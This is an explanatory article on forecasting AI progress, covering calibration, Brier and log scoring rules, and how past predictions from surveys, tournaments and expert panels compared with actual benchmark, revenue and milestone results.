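# How to avoid being repeatedly surprised by AI progress: updating forecasts and weighing minority predictions

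## What a forecast is, and when a surprise shows that something is wrong

AI forecasting means stating in advance, in numbers, what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do and by when. Academics run surveys, websites collect predictions from volunteers, and a few organisations pay forecasters for accuracy. Much of the interest is in artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Results have often come sooner than most forecasters expected, and long-range forecasts have moved earlier in response. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked, describes one such shift. Between surveys of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, the median date for machines that outperform humans at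 every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

Some people had expected fast progress all along. A minority prediction is a forecast far from the median of the relevant experts or forecasters at the time. People still disagree about how much weight such predictions deserve, and settling this requires a way to tell a bad forecast from an unlucky one.

### Distributions, intervals and calibration

If a forecaster is asked how high the best AI system will score on a mathematics test by the end of next June and answers only "50%", nobody can tell whether a score of 45% or 80% would show that her forecast was wrong. A forecast distribution gives a probability to every possible outcome. Its median is the value with half the probability on either side, and its 90th percentile is the value with 90% of the probability below it. An 80% interval usually runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, which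 leaves a 10% chance that the result falls below the interval and a 10% chance that it falls above.

In July 2022, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt made forecasts of this kind for two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. MATH is a set of mathematics problems, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects. Steinhardt (2023) reported in *AI forecasting two years in* that the best MATH score a year later fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the best MMLU score at the 66th. He had expected slightly too much on MATH and too little on MMLU, but neither result was a surprise.

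Forecasts of dates work the same way. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, asks when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. One snapshot, with about 1,800 forecasters, had a median of 3 September 2027 and a range from September 2026 to November 2029. The range extends further after the median than before it, which is common for dates, because an event can't happen before the forecast is made but can happen very late. These figures change over time, and in late July 2026 the median was August 2028.

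Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A well-calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), an early check from the US Weather Bureau, tabulated 85 forecasts of rain. When the forecast probability was 80% or more, it rained half the time. The forecaster knew something about rain, since it rained more often when he gave higher probabilities, but he needed to lower his numbers.

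### Two scoring rules

Calibration alone doesn't make anyone useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning has perfect calibration and never helps a single person decide about an umbrella. A scoring rule takes account of both things, calibration and the ability to tell one case from another, by turning each forecast and its outcome into a number. The two common rules are penalties, so lower is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write them in essentially this form, with p for the forecast probability and y equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

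Brier score = (p − y)²

log score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Say two forecasters consider whether an AI system will pass some test by December. One gives it 10%, the other 60%.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Log, event happens | Brier, event doesn't happen | Log, event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.92 |

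The system passes, and the 10% forecaster scores much worse under both rules. She may still have had good reasons for her forecast. Over many questions, events that someone gives a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

A forecaster can't improve her expected Brier or log score by exaggerating. If she believes an event is 60% likely but writes 90% to look bold, her expected Brier penalty, given her belief, is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, compared with 0.24 if she writes 60%. Her expected log penalty is 0.98 instead of 0.67. Waghmare and Ziegel call a scoring rule strictly proper when stating one's true belief is the only way to minimise the expected penalty, and the Brier and log scores are both strictly proper.

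The Brier and log scores treat near-certain forecasts very differently. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier penalty of 0.980 and one who gave it 0.1% gets 0.998, so the Brier score barely distinguishes "unlikely" from "practically never". The forecasters' log penalties are further apart, at 4.6 and 6.9. This matters for AI because the cases worth arguing about are often results that most forecasters thought close to impossible. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, recommends always including the log score, partly because it translates directly into probabilities. In the December example, the log penalties differ by 1.79, the natural logarithm of 6, because the event was six times as probable under one forecast as under the other. This ratio of an observation's probabilities under two hypotheses is called the likelihood ratio.

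Published scores depend on which scoring rule was used. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the tournament site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score, and that proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently. Brier's original version added the errors on "rain" and "no rain", so it ranged from 0 to 2, and a score from his paper is twice what the formula above would give.

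### What forecasters measure and what they reason from

Most AI forecasting questions that anyone can score come from benchmarks, but a benchmark becomes less useful as models approach its maximum score. According to Sarma and colleagues, the language model GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, after which many leading models clustered in the high 80s. The time horizon has more room to rise. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon at 50% means the system succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the system itself may need far less time.

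A base rate is how often, or how fast, something has happened in comparable past cases. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions, a base rate of 30%. A forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another could do no better than say 30% every time, which would score 0.42 on Brier's scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, and skill is measured by the difference between the two scores.

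Forecasters who take the outside view predict from comparable past cases, without a detailed model of the case at hand. Those who take the inside view start from a model of the causes at work in the case. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere illustrates both with a person thinking of founding a company. She can look up how often start-ups succeed, how often new businesses of any kind do, and how her friends' companies fared. Or she can list the steps needed to succeed and estimate the probability of each. If she needs three things to go right and gives them 80%, 50% and 50%, each conditional on the ones before, her estimated chance of success is 20%. In AI, the usual outside view is trend extrapolation, a forecast that a measured quantity will keep changing at its past rate on a stated scale.

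Superforecasters are generalists with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. They know how to forecast but may know little about machine learning, while AI researchers tend to have the opposite problem. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for giving either kind of expertise more weight on AGI questions.

### One surprise and many

Even a calibrated forecaster is regularly surprised. One result in ten should land above her 90th percentile and one in ten below her 10th. On four unrelated questions, the chance that at least one result lands above her 90th percentile is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. A single surprising benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the person who didn't expect it forecasts badly.

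With more results, a forecaster can test calibration properly by recording the percentile of the forecast at which each result fell. (For questions about dates, the scale is reversed, so that early arrival counts as a high percentile.) If the forecasts are calibrated, these percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100 and their histogram is flat. *Forecasting: theory and practice* (2020), a survey of the field, explains the other shapes. A U shape means the distributions were too narrow, a hump in the middle means they were too wide, and a systematic bias makes the histogram lopsided. A forecaster with a U-shaped histogram needs wider intervals, but one whose results cluster near the top needs to move the whole forecast up, because widening alone would only hide the problem.

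A set of results can reveal bias even when no single result is dramatic. If eight independent results all land above the forecaster's median but none lands above the 90th percentile, people may not remember being surprised. Yet if the forecasts were calibrated, all eight results would land above the median in only one of every 256 such sets, on average.

If four independent results all land above a forecaster's 90th percentile, it would be very hard to keep believing that her forecasts were sound. A calibrated forecaster has a 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 chance of this, or 1 in 10,000.

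That calculation depends almost entirely on the four results being independent. Suppose instead that in one year in ten, a general jump in language models carries all four above the 90th percentile, and that in other years none gets there. Each forecast is still perfectly calibrated on its own, but the chance of four out of four is now 1 in 10.

A milder version is more realistic. Suppose each result has a 55% chance of passing the 90th percentile in a jump year and a 5% chance in an ordinary year, which again averages to 10% per question. The chance that all four pass is then 0.1 × 0.55⁴ + 0.9 × 0.05⁴, or about 0.9% (1 in 109). That is still low enough to count against the forecaster, but it is about ninety times the naive estimate of 1 in 10,000, which treats the results as independent.

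There is decent evidence that AI results share causes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on different benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was still 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. A separate Epoch AI analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found that a single component accounts for about half the variance in a large set of scores. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that all 28 pairwise correlations among eight benchmarks were positive.

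These correlations are between scores, though, while the percentile test concerns forecast errors. The scores agree partly because a 2025 model beats a 2019 model on nearly everything, and a forecaster who expected that general rise could still make unrelated mistakes on each benchmark. The correlations do support the claim that if the general rise is faster than she expected, her forecasts will probably be too low on many benchmarks at once. Epoch AI leaves open whether one underlying ability drives the pattern or developers pay for each improvement separately. This may not matter much here, since an unexpected surge of investment would also raise many scores together.

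*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes a real case like this, from the first year of a forecasting contest that Steinhardt's group set up. Results on MATH and MMLU were both far out in the upper tail of the forecasts. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on a video benchmark and somewhat slower on a test of robustness to misleading images. The two extreme results were both on benchmarks for language models, so it would be a stretch to count them as two separate pieces of evidence against the forecasters.

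Results from different years are stronger evidence than several results from the same year, provided that the forecaster had a chance to revise in between. If she made her forecasts for the next four years on one afternoon, a single wrong assumption can affect all of them. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) warns that errors in forecasts from the same date may be correlated, which can break the assumptions of a standard test for evenness. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) argues that the established tools do not fully account for forecasts made in sequence. Even when several misses share a cause, that only partly excuses them. A forecaster who knows that general jumps happen should already include them in her distribution, at roughly the rate they occur. If a jump surprises her in three years out of four, the rate she assumed was almost certainly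 wrong.

Surprises have to be counted in both directions, because counting only the fast ones will make any set of forecasts look biased towards slowness, even a perfectly calibrated one. *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?*, a contest essay on Metaculus, reviews whether fast progress had surprised the platform's community in nine areas of AI. It finds two yeses (the game StarCraft and programming), one "kinda", three noes and three too early to call. The essay acknowledges that it set no threshold for "surprise" in advance and kept no explicit count of slow surprises. There was at least one of these, since the date forecasters had predicted for mastery of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* had passed two and a half years earlier.

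Being surprised is normal, and a forecaster who is never surprised has made her intervals too wide. Forecasts need correcting when the surprises are repeatedly in the same direction, on questions that do not all depend on one event.

### Why nobody can score an AGI forecast yet

These tests don't work for AGI forecasts. Scoring a forecast requires an outcome, and the percentile test requires many, but as Sarma and colleagues point out, no AGI forecasts have resolved. Median dates have moved steadily towards the present. This suggests that something may be wrong with the forecasts, since honest revisions should go both ways, but the shift is a change of opinion rather than an outcome.

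People may not even agree on whether the outcome has happened. The consultancy Forrester has already declared AGI reached in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, using criteria it wrote down in August 2025. Metaculus forecasters, using other criteria, were still giving dates in the future. Sempere reports that a colleague counted at least five definitions of "human-level AGI" in use. The choice of definition can shift a forecast by decades. The 2023 survey gave 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but a median of 2116 for full automation of labour.

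So the evidence about skill has to come from questions that resolve sooner, such as what the best score on a benchmark will be at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, for instance, found that the median forecasts were mostly close, except on one cybersecurity benchmark, where the median was 20 percentage points too low.

Such a record may not carry over well to AGI. Sempere worries that short-term questions teach forecasters to predict little change, a habit that scores well until a large change comes. He imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. Suppose one forecaster says 2% every year and another says 0.1%. There is a 67% chance that nothing has happened after twenty years. The 0.1% forecaster then has the better record under either scoring rule, though her forecast is too low by a factor of twenty. If the catastrophe happens the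 next year, her log penalty for that year is 6.9 and the other forecaster's is 3.9, a difference much larger than the lead of about 0.4 she had built up.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and subject experts, the largest attempt to connect short-run and long-run forecasts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate. The institute wanted to use those scores to judge whose long-run views deserved more trust. But its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk, so the scores give no reason to trust the worried participants more than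 the unworried ones, or the reverse.

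## How AI forecasts have turned out

### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group offered a $5,000 prize pool per question for forecasts of AI progress on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities under a proper scoring rule. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score on four benchmarks at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU and two vision tests. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise actions in short videos, and adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether it can classify images that an attacker has altered to mislead it.

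When the contest opened, the best system solved 6.9% of the MATH problems. The forecasters' central estimate for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the best score was 50.3%. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*, a 2023 review of such forecasts, the forecasters had thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. They expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57.1%, and it reached about 68%. They were closer on vision, where the best score on adversarial CIFAR-10 fell somewhat short of the 70.4% they had predicted.

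The size of the MATH miss was partly luck. Nearly all of the jump came from one system, Minerva, whose developers released their paper within a day of the deadline. Until then the best published score was about 7%, so if the question had closed two days earlier, the 12.7% forecast would have been slightly too high. Even so, the result came about three years earlier than expected, since the same forecasters had predicted that MATH scores would reach 52% only in June 2025.

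Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution they could enter, which probably hurt them on MMLU but doesn't explain their error on MATH. He had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, which used a tool without that limit. The 50.3% result on MATH was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026, four years later.

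Machine-learning researchers would probably have done no better. In 2021 Steinhardt wrote that the 52% forecast for 2025 surprised him and that he doubted his own range would have reached 50%, although he thought he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. The paper that introduced MATH had reported that scores were rising very slowly with model size and that, on existing trends, larger models alone would not bring substantial progress. A forecaster who extended that trend would have missed by at least as much as the Hypermind forecasters did.

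The forecasts for June 2023 had mixed results. Steinhardt and the Metaculus community both forecast well, with Metaculus expecting slightly more progress than he did. The best MATH score was 69.6%, within the Hypermind forecasters' range, but they missed again on MMLU. Their median in July 2022 was 72.5%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, far outside their distribution. Steinhardt had published an objection in advance, estimating that combining two existing methods would already give 74.2%. The Hypermind forecasters could have read it, since their forecasts closed a month after his.

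Steinhardt judged a comparison that included his own forecasts, and it covered only two questions. It shows that someone could have foreseen the 2023 results in mid-2022, but it is too little evidence to rank the platforms.

### Researchers' dates for milestones

In 2016, AI Impacts, a forecasting project led by Katja Grace, surveyed 352 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry as well as a person or writing a history essay for a high school class. About seven years later, the writer Scott Alexander graded their predictions in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He counted six milestones that came earlier than the median predicted date and six that came later, and concluded that the researchers had been about right overall.

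Planned Obsolescence noted that AI had progressed faster in language and programming than the researchers expected, and more slowly in games and robotics. The researchers expected an AI system to write simple sorting code in Python in 2026, but one did so in 2021. They also expected one to beat the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds* by 2020, but none had done so by the time Alexander wrote.

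In the dates he lists, all six milestones that came early had a median date of 2026, and none of the eleven that the researchers had dated to 2023 or sooner came early. So the researchers were too optimistic about several milestones that seemed close and too pessimistic about at least six that seemed a decade away, and these errors cancelled out in the total.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, mostly with new people. This time Alexander, writing in 2023, found nine milestones to grade, and all nine had come early. That count is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it seems, because the earliest median date was 2024 and so no milestone could yet have been late. The stronger evidence is that the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. Calibrated forecasters would expect about three of 32 milestones to arrive that early.

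At least three of the nine milestones had already been reached when the researchers answered the survey. An AI system had beaten top poker players in 2019, for example, but the researchers' median date for that was 2027. By the judges' count, ChatGPT reached five more three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years. Those five wrong forecasts shouldn't count as separate failures, because all five milestones came with the same product. Still, the researchers also predicted the order of the milestones poorly. The correlation between the predicted and actual order was between 0.1 and 0.2.

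### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the XPT, was a more careful exercise. From June to October, superforecasters and subject experts wrote down forecasts and their reasons, discussed both in teams, and revised them. They could win prizes for accuracy and for arguments that helped others forecast better. Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, lists the 169 participants as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but also reports answers from 88 superforecasters to one question, so the two numbers are almost certainly swapped.

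The experts were not typical of their fields. Readers who discussed the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted figures from the full report showing that 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about AI. The readers also quoted dropout rates of 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters. Anyone who stayed for four months was probably more interested in the subject than most researchers.

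Of the 38 questions (out of 172) that have resolved so far, four concerned what AI systems could do. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts, and the Olympiad question asked when an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute worked out how much probability each group had given to what happened:

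| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual result two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, those ratios would multiply to about 65 in the experts' favour, but a single advance in language models would help with all four.

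The experts did better on AI but not over all 38 questions, where only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most and least accurate groups. Climate technology is part of the reason. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. The experts were too optimistic by a wider margin both times. Their lead on AI may therefore reflect a general habit among specialists of expecting rapid progress, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for climate technology.

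The superforecasters did poorly on AI partly because they didn't know the latest results. Steinhardt pointed out that in the tournament's first stage, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was only 55%, at about the time Minerva reached 50.3%. They later raised their forecasts.

Discussion didn't always improve the forecasts. The experts and superforecasters both ended up predicting that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost only about $100–180 million, while Planned Obsolescence predicted in 2023 that the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. One Planned Obsolescence reader said the experts had started well above the superforecasters on the 2030 question and came down after talking to them. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group persuaded the other much on the larger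 questions about AI risk, and that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

The institute also compared forecasters with two mechanical rules, one predicting that each quantity won't change and the other that its past trend will continue. Individual forecasters failed to beat either rule. The median of all the forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation. That was enough to give weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not enough to show that it beat the trend rule.

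The rule that expects no change did well overall because many of the 38 questions were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that move slowly. The institute gives the same explanation for the success of the trend rule. The no-change rule can't have done well on MATH or MMLU, where scores rose enormously. The comparison therefore provides some evidence about forecasting in general but very little about AI benchmarks, and it doesn't prove that people should have extended the AI trends.

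Alexander reports a somewhat similar test of Metaculus. Its forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions beat a simple formula that predicts from how often something has happened before. They also beat the formula on the 56 questions about AI, but by a smaller margin (0.88 instead of 1.25 on the scale used). AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, or Metaculus may ask harder questions about it.

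### The AI Digest survey for 2025

By the end of 2024, people who followed AI had seen several rounds of forecasts come out too low. The website AI Digest then ran a survey on where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The 421 respondents were recruited mostly through its newsletter and social media. Nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On each question, between 111 and 149 respondents also gave an optional 80% interval. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

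| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% intervals that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
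| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

This is a much better record than that of 2021, and the intervals contained the actual results about as often as they should have, except on revenue. The most accurate median, on FrontierMath, was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The combined median was almost exactly right because these errors offset each other.

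The forecasters predicted higher scores on SWE-bench Verified than models achieved. They argued that developers tune their models for this benchmark, and that scores tend to climb quickly once they leave the bottom of the scale. Epoch AI found these arguments sound and was puzzled that scores had stopped rising near 81%, since it estimated that only 5–10% of the problems were faulty.

In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, the ones that models often failed, and reported that at least 59% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That makes at least 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A system that solved every problem correctly could therefore have scored about 84%, so the 88% forecast was perhaps reasonable for coding ability even though it predicted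 the score poorly.

The largest miss was revenue. Respondents guessed barely half the true figure, though they were more bullish about AI than almost any other group. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on a number for OpenAI from August 2024. By December the three companies were nearer $6.4 billion. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, when it grew by a factor of about 4.8. Even tripling from $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

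Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the danger levels it assigns to its own models. They gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and all three levels rose. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before the question could resolve. The average Brier score for the three was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. On biological risks, many respondents doubted that a model could meaningfully help people without expert training, but Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 can.

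Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to give higher forecasts than the others for the following year's results on five benchmarks. Their forecasts scored slightly worse, although the difference could be due to chance.

### The LEAP panel and Todd's comparison

The Forecasting Research Institute collects forecasts every month from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, people in industry, economists and superforecasters. In a round that closed on 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the round closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating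 progress.

A reader of that article fairly objected that the test set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's 33% means five solved problems and the panel's forecast of 14% means about two. When the panel answered, each of the leading models had solved just one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved two more than the earlier models combined. The forecast was still too low, but only by about three problems, and it would be unwise to conclude much from that about progress in general.

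Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared several of its forecasts with events the following autumn. He reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that most people expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July. Most people thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

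His own forecasts were higher than most, but some were still far too low. He expected a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. Between those dates, Epoch AI corrected errors that affected 42% of the problems, as it explains in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, so the two scores may not come from quite the same test. On LiveCodeBench Pro, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but he gives the score at the end of 2025 as 53%. The institute's figure is 33%. The problems change over time, so the two figures may refer to different sets of problems.

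Todd counts three of his formal forecasts as within his intervals and two as much too slow. He already knew the outcomes when he chose the questions for this comparison and graded his own answers.

The timing also biases his comparison toward finding that forecasts were too low. He published it in October 2026, and many of the forecasts are for the end of that year. A best score can only go up, so a forecast of one can be proved too low before the year ends, but not too high. Todd's own median forecast for the revenue of the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he says may turn out too high, but it doesn't count as a miss yet. The first LEAP results have the same problem, and so did Alexander's grading of the 2022 survey. A fair count would include only questions that have closed.

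Todd reports that some forecasts were right and others were too fast. He and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. He thinks the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and that someone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have forecast well. He puts actual progress at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario meant to show very rapid development.

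Todd's most striking example is mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers, and their median date for an AI system solving an unsolved problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each, was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids.

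Nobody has formally validated that solution, and Todd writes that this could take several years, so for now the researchers' forecast about a Millennium problem has only probably failed. He also says that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. That claim rests on 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released that month. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, OpenAI acknowledges that results without a formal proof could contain errors. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

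Whether an older forecast about mathematics was wrong depends less on a single proof. Researchers in the 2016 survey expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, and those in the 2022 survey expected it in 2037. If even a small share of OpenAI's manuscripts are correct and meet that standard, both dates were far too late.

### Who was wrong, about what, and why

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly language models would improve at mathematics, programming and written tests, and how much people would pay for them. They have expected advances in robotics, some video games and resistance to misleading images, as well as public alarm, to come sooner than they did. Responding to the MATH results by predicting faster progress everywhere would have made the laundry and *Angry Birds* forecasts worse.

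Superforecasters did worse than subject experts on the AI questions in the XPT. In the LEAP panel the two groups usually agree, and where they differ the experts tend to expect more progress. The most accurate benchmark forecasts came from people who had chosen to follow AI closely, such as Steinhardt, the Metaculus community in 2022 and the readers of AI Digest. Their accuracy probably comes more from knowing the current state of the field than from any general theory about its future, since AI Digest respondents who expected human-level machines early were no more accurate than the others.

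There were fewer separate surprises than missed forecasts. The XPT participants, the researchers in the 2022 survey and the Hypermind forecasters in their second year all underestimated the same generation of language models at about the same time. The MATH result of June 2022 came from a slightly earlier system. Faster growth since 2024 accounts for most of the later misses on benchmarks and perhaps some of those on revenue. That makes two or three episodes instead of a dozen. Forecasters had time to revise their views between them, so the episodes are some evidence, though not overwhelming, of a persistent tendency to underestimate the speed of progress on these subjects.

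Only a minority of forecasters wrote down their reasons, but those reasons help to explain the lean. Epoch AI had a few dozen explanations for the Cybench forecasts. Some people based their number on how hard the tasks were, without looking at how fast scores on the benchmark had been rising. Others wrongly expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny.

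Forecasters often start from out-of-date information. Some of the AI Digest respondents worked from a SWE-bench score of 55% when o3 had already reached about 72%, and the researchers in the 2022 survey gave future dates for things that had already happened. The best score can change sevenfold in a day, so a forecaster who is six months behind will usually start too low.

Alexander suggests that many survey answers expressed how hard a task felt rather than a forecast of when AI would do it. Researchers surveyed in 2016 put tasks that sounded easy about three years away, middling ones five to ten years away and hard ones about fifty, and the 2022 group did much the same. When people answer this way, the predicted date moves later as time passes. He found that over the six years between the surveys, the median milestone moved three years later, halfway between keeping the same date and staying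 the same number of years away. Such answers can seem accurate for years and then suddenly prove wrong, when tasks that sound middling turn out to be months away.

The XPT teams knew about the earlier misses and drew opposite lessons from them. Hadshar's summary of their arguments about when advanced AI would arrive lists people's poor record of forecasting advanced AI as a reason to expect it late, and faster-than-predicted recent progress as a reason to expect it soon. Both statements were true, but the first comes mainly from predictions of human-level AI and the second from predictions about benchmarks. Forecasters can't work out from either one how much to change their estimates.

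Todd describes his own errors more specifically. He had thought about benchmark scores in percentage points, but early scores multiply at a roughly constant rate, so going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. In early 2025 he also couldn't tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last or return to the older rate. He often forecast about halfway between the two, but the faster rate continued.

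## Choosing the base rate: extending a trend

Todd's two errors, thinking in percentage points and forecasting halfway between two growth rates, came from his choice of base rate. The choice of base rate usually determines most of a forecast before the forecaster considers any details of the case.

METR, a research group that tests AI systems' abilities, publishes the best-known measurements of time horizons. Its *Time horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Suppose a forecaster who knows only these two figures wants to predict the longest horizon in February 2026. If she assumes no change, she predicts one hour. If she assumes the same gain in minutes per year as before, she predicts about an hour and a half. If she assumes that horizons keep doubling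 every 174 days, as they did on average between the two models, she predicts about four hours.

For February 2028, the same three assumptions give 1 hour, 2.4 hours and 78 hours. The choice among them probably matters more than anything she could learn about a particular company's plans. METR later estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the best model of February 2026, so even the highest of her three forecasts for that month would have been too low.

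### Why people underestimate doubling

People find it hard to project steady doubling by intuition. In *Misperception of exponential growth*, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to continue number series and graphs that grew exponentially, meaning by a constant multiple. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. The errors were larger when growth was faster. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities helped.

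In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found the same mistake early in the pandemic, when people in the United States tended to think that cases were rising by a constant number. Their results are more encouraging about a remedy, since participants gave higher estimates after the researchers told them how to avoid the mistake.

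Wagenaar and Sagaria knew the right answers because they had built the series. Nobody knows in advance whether growth in AI will continue, so a low forecast doesn't prove that the forecaster has this bias. Forecasters can avoid the bias by calculating growth instead of guessing it. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, the epidemiologist Kucharski suggests two rules of thumb. Something that grows by x% a week doubles in about 72/x weeks, and ten doublings multiply it by about a thousand. He also advises people to write their predictions down, because those who fail to imagine exponential growth may later avoid remembering that they failed.

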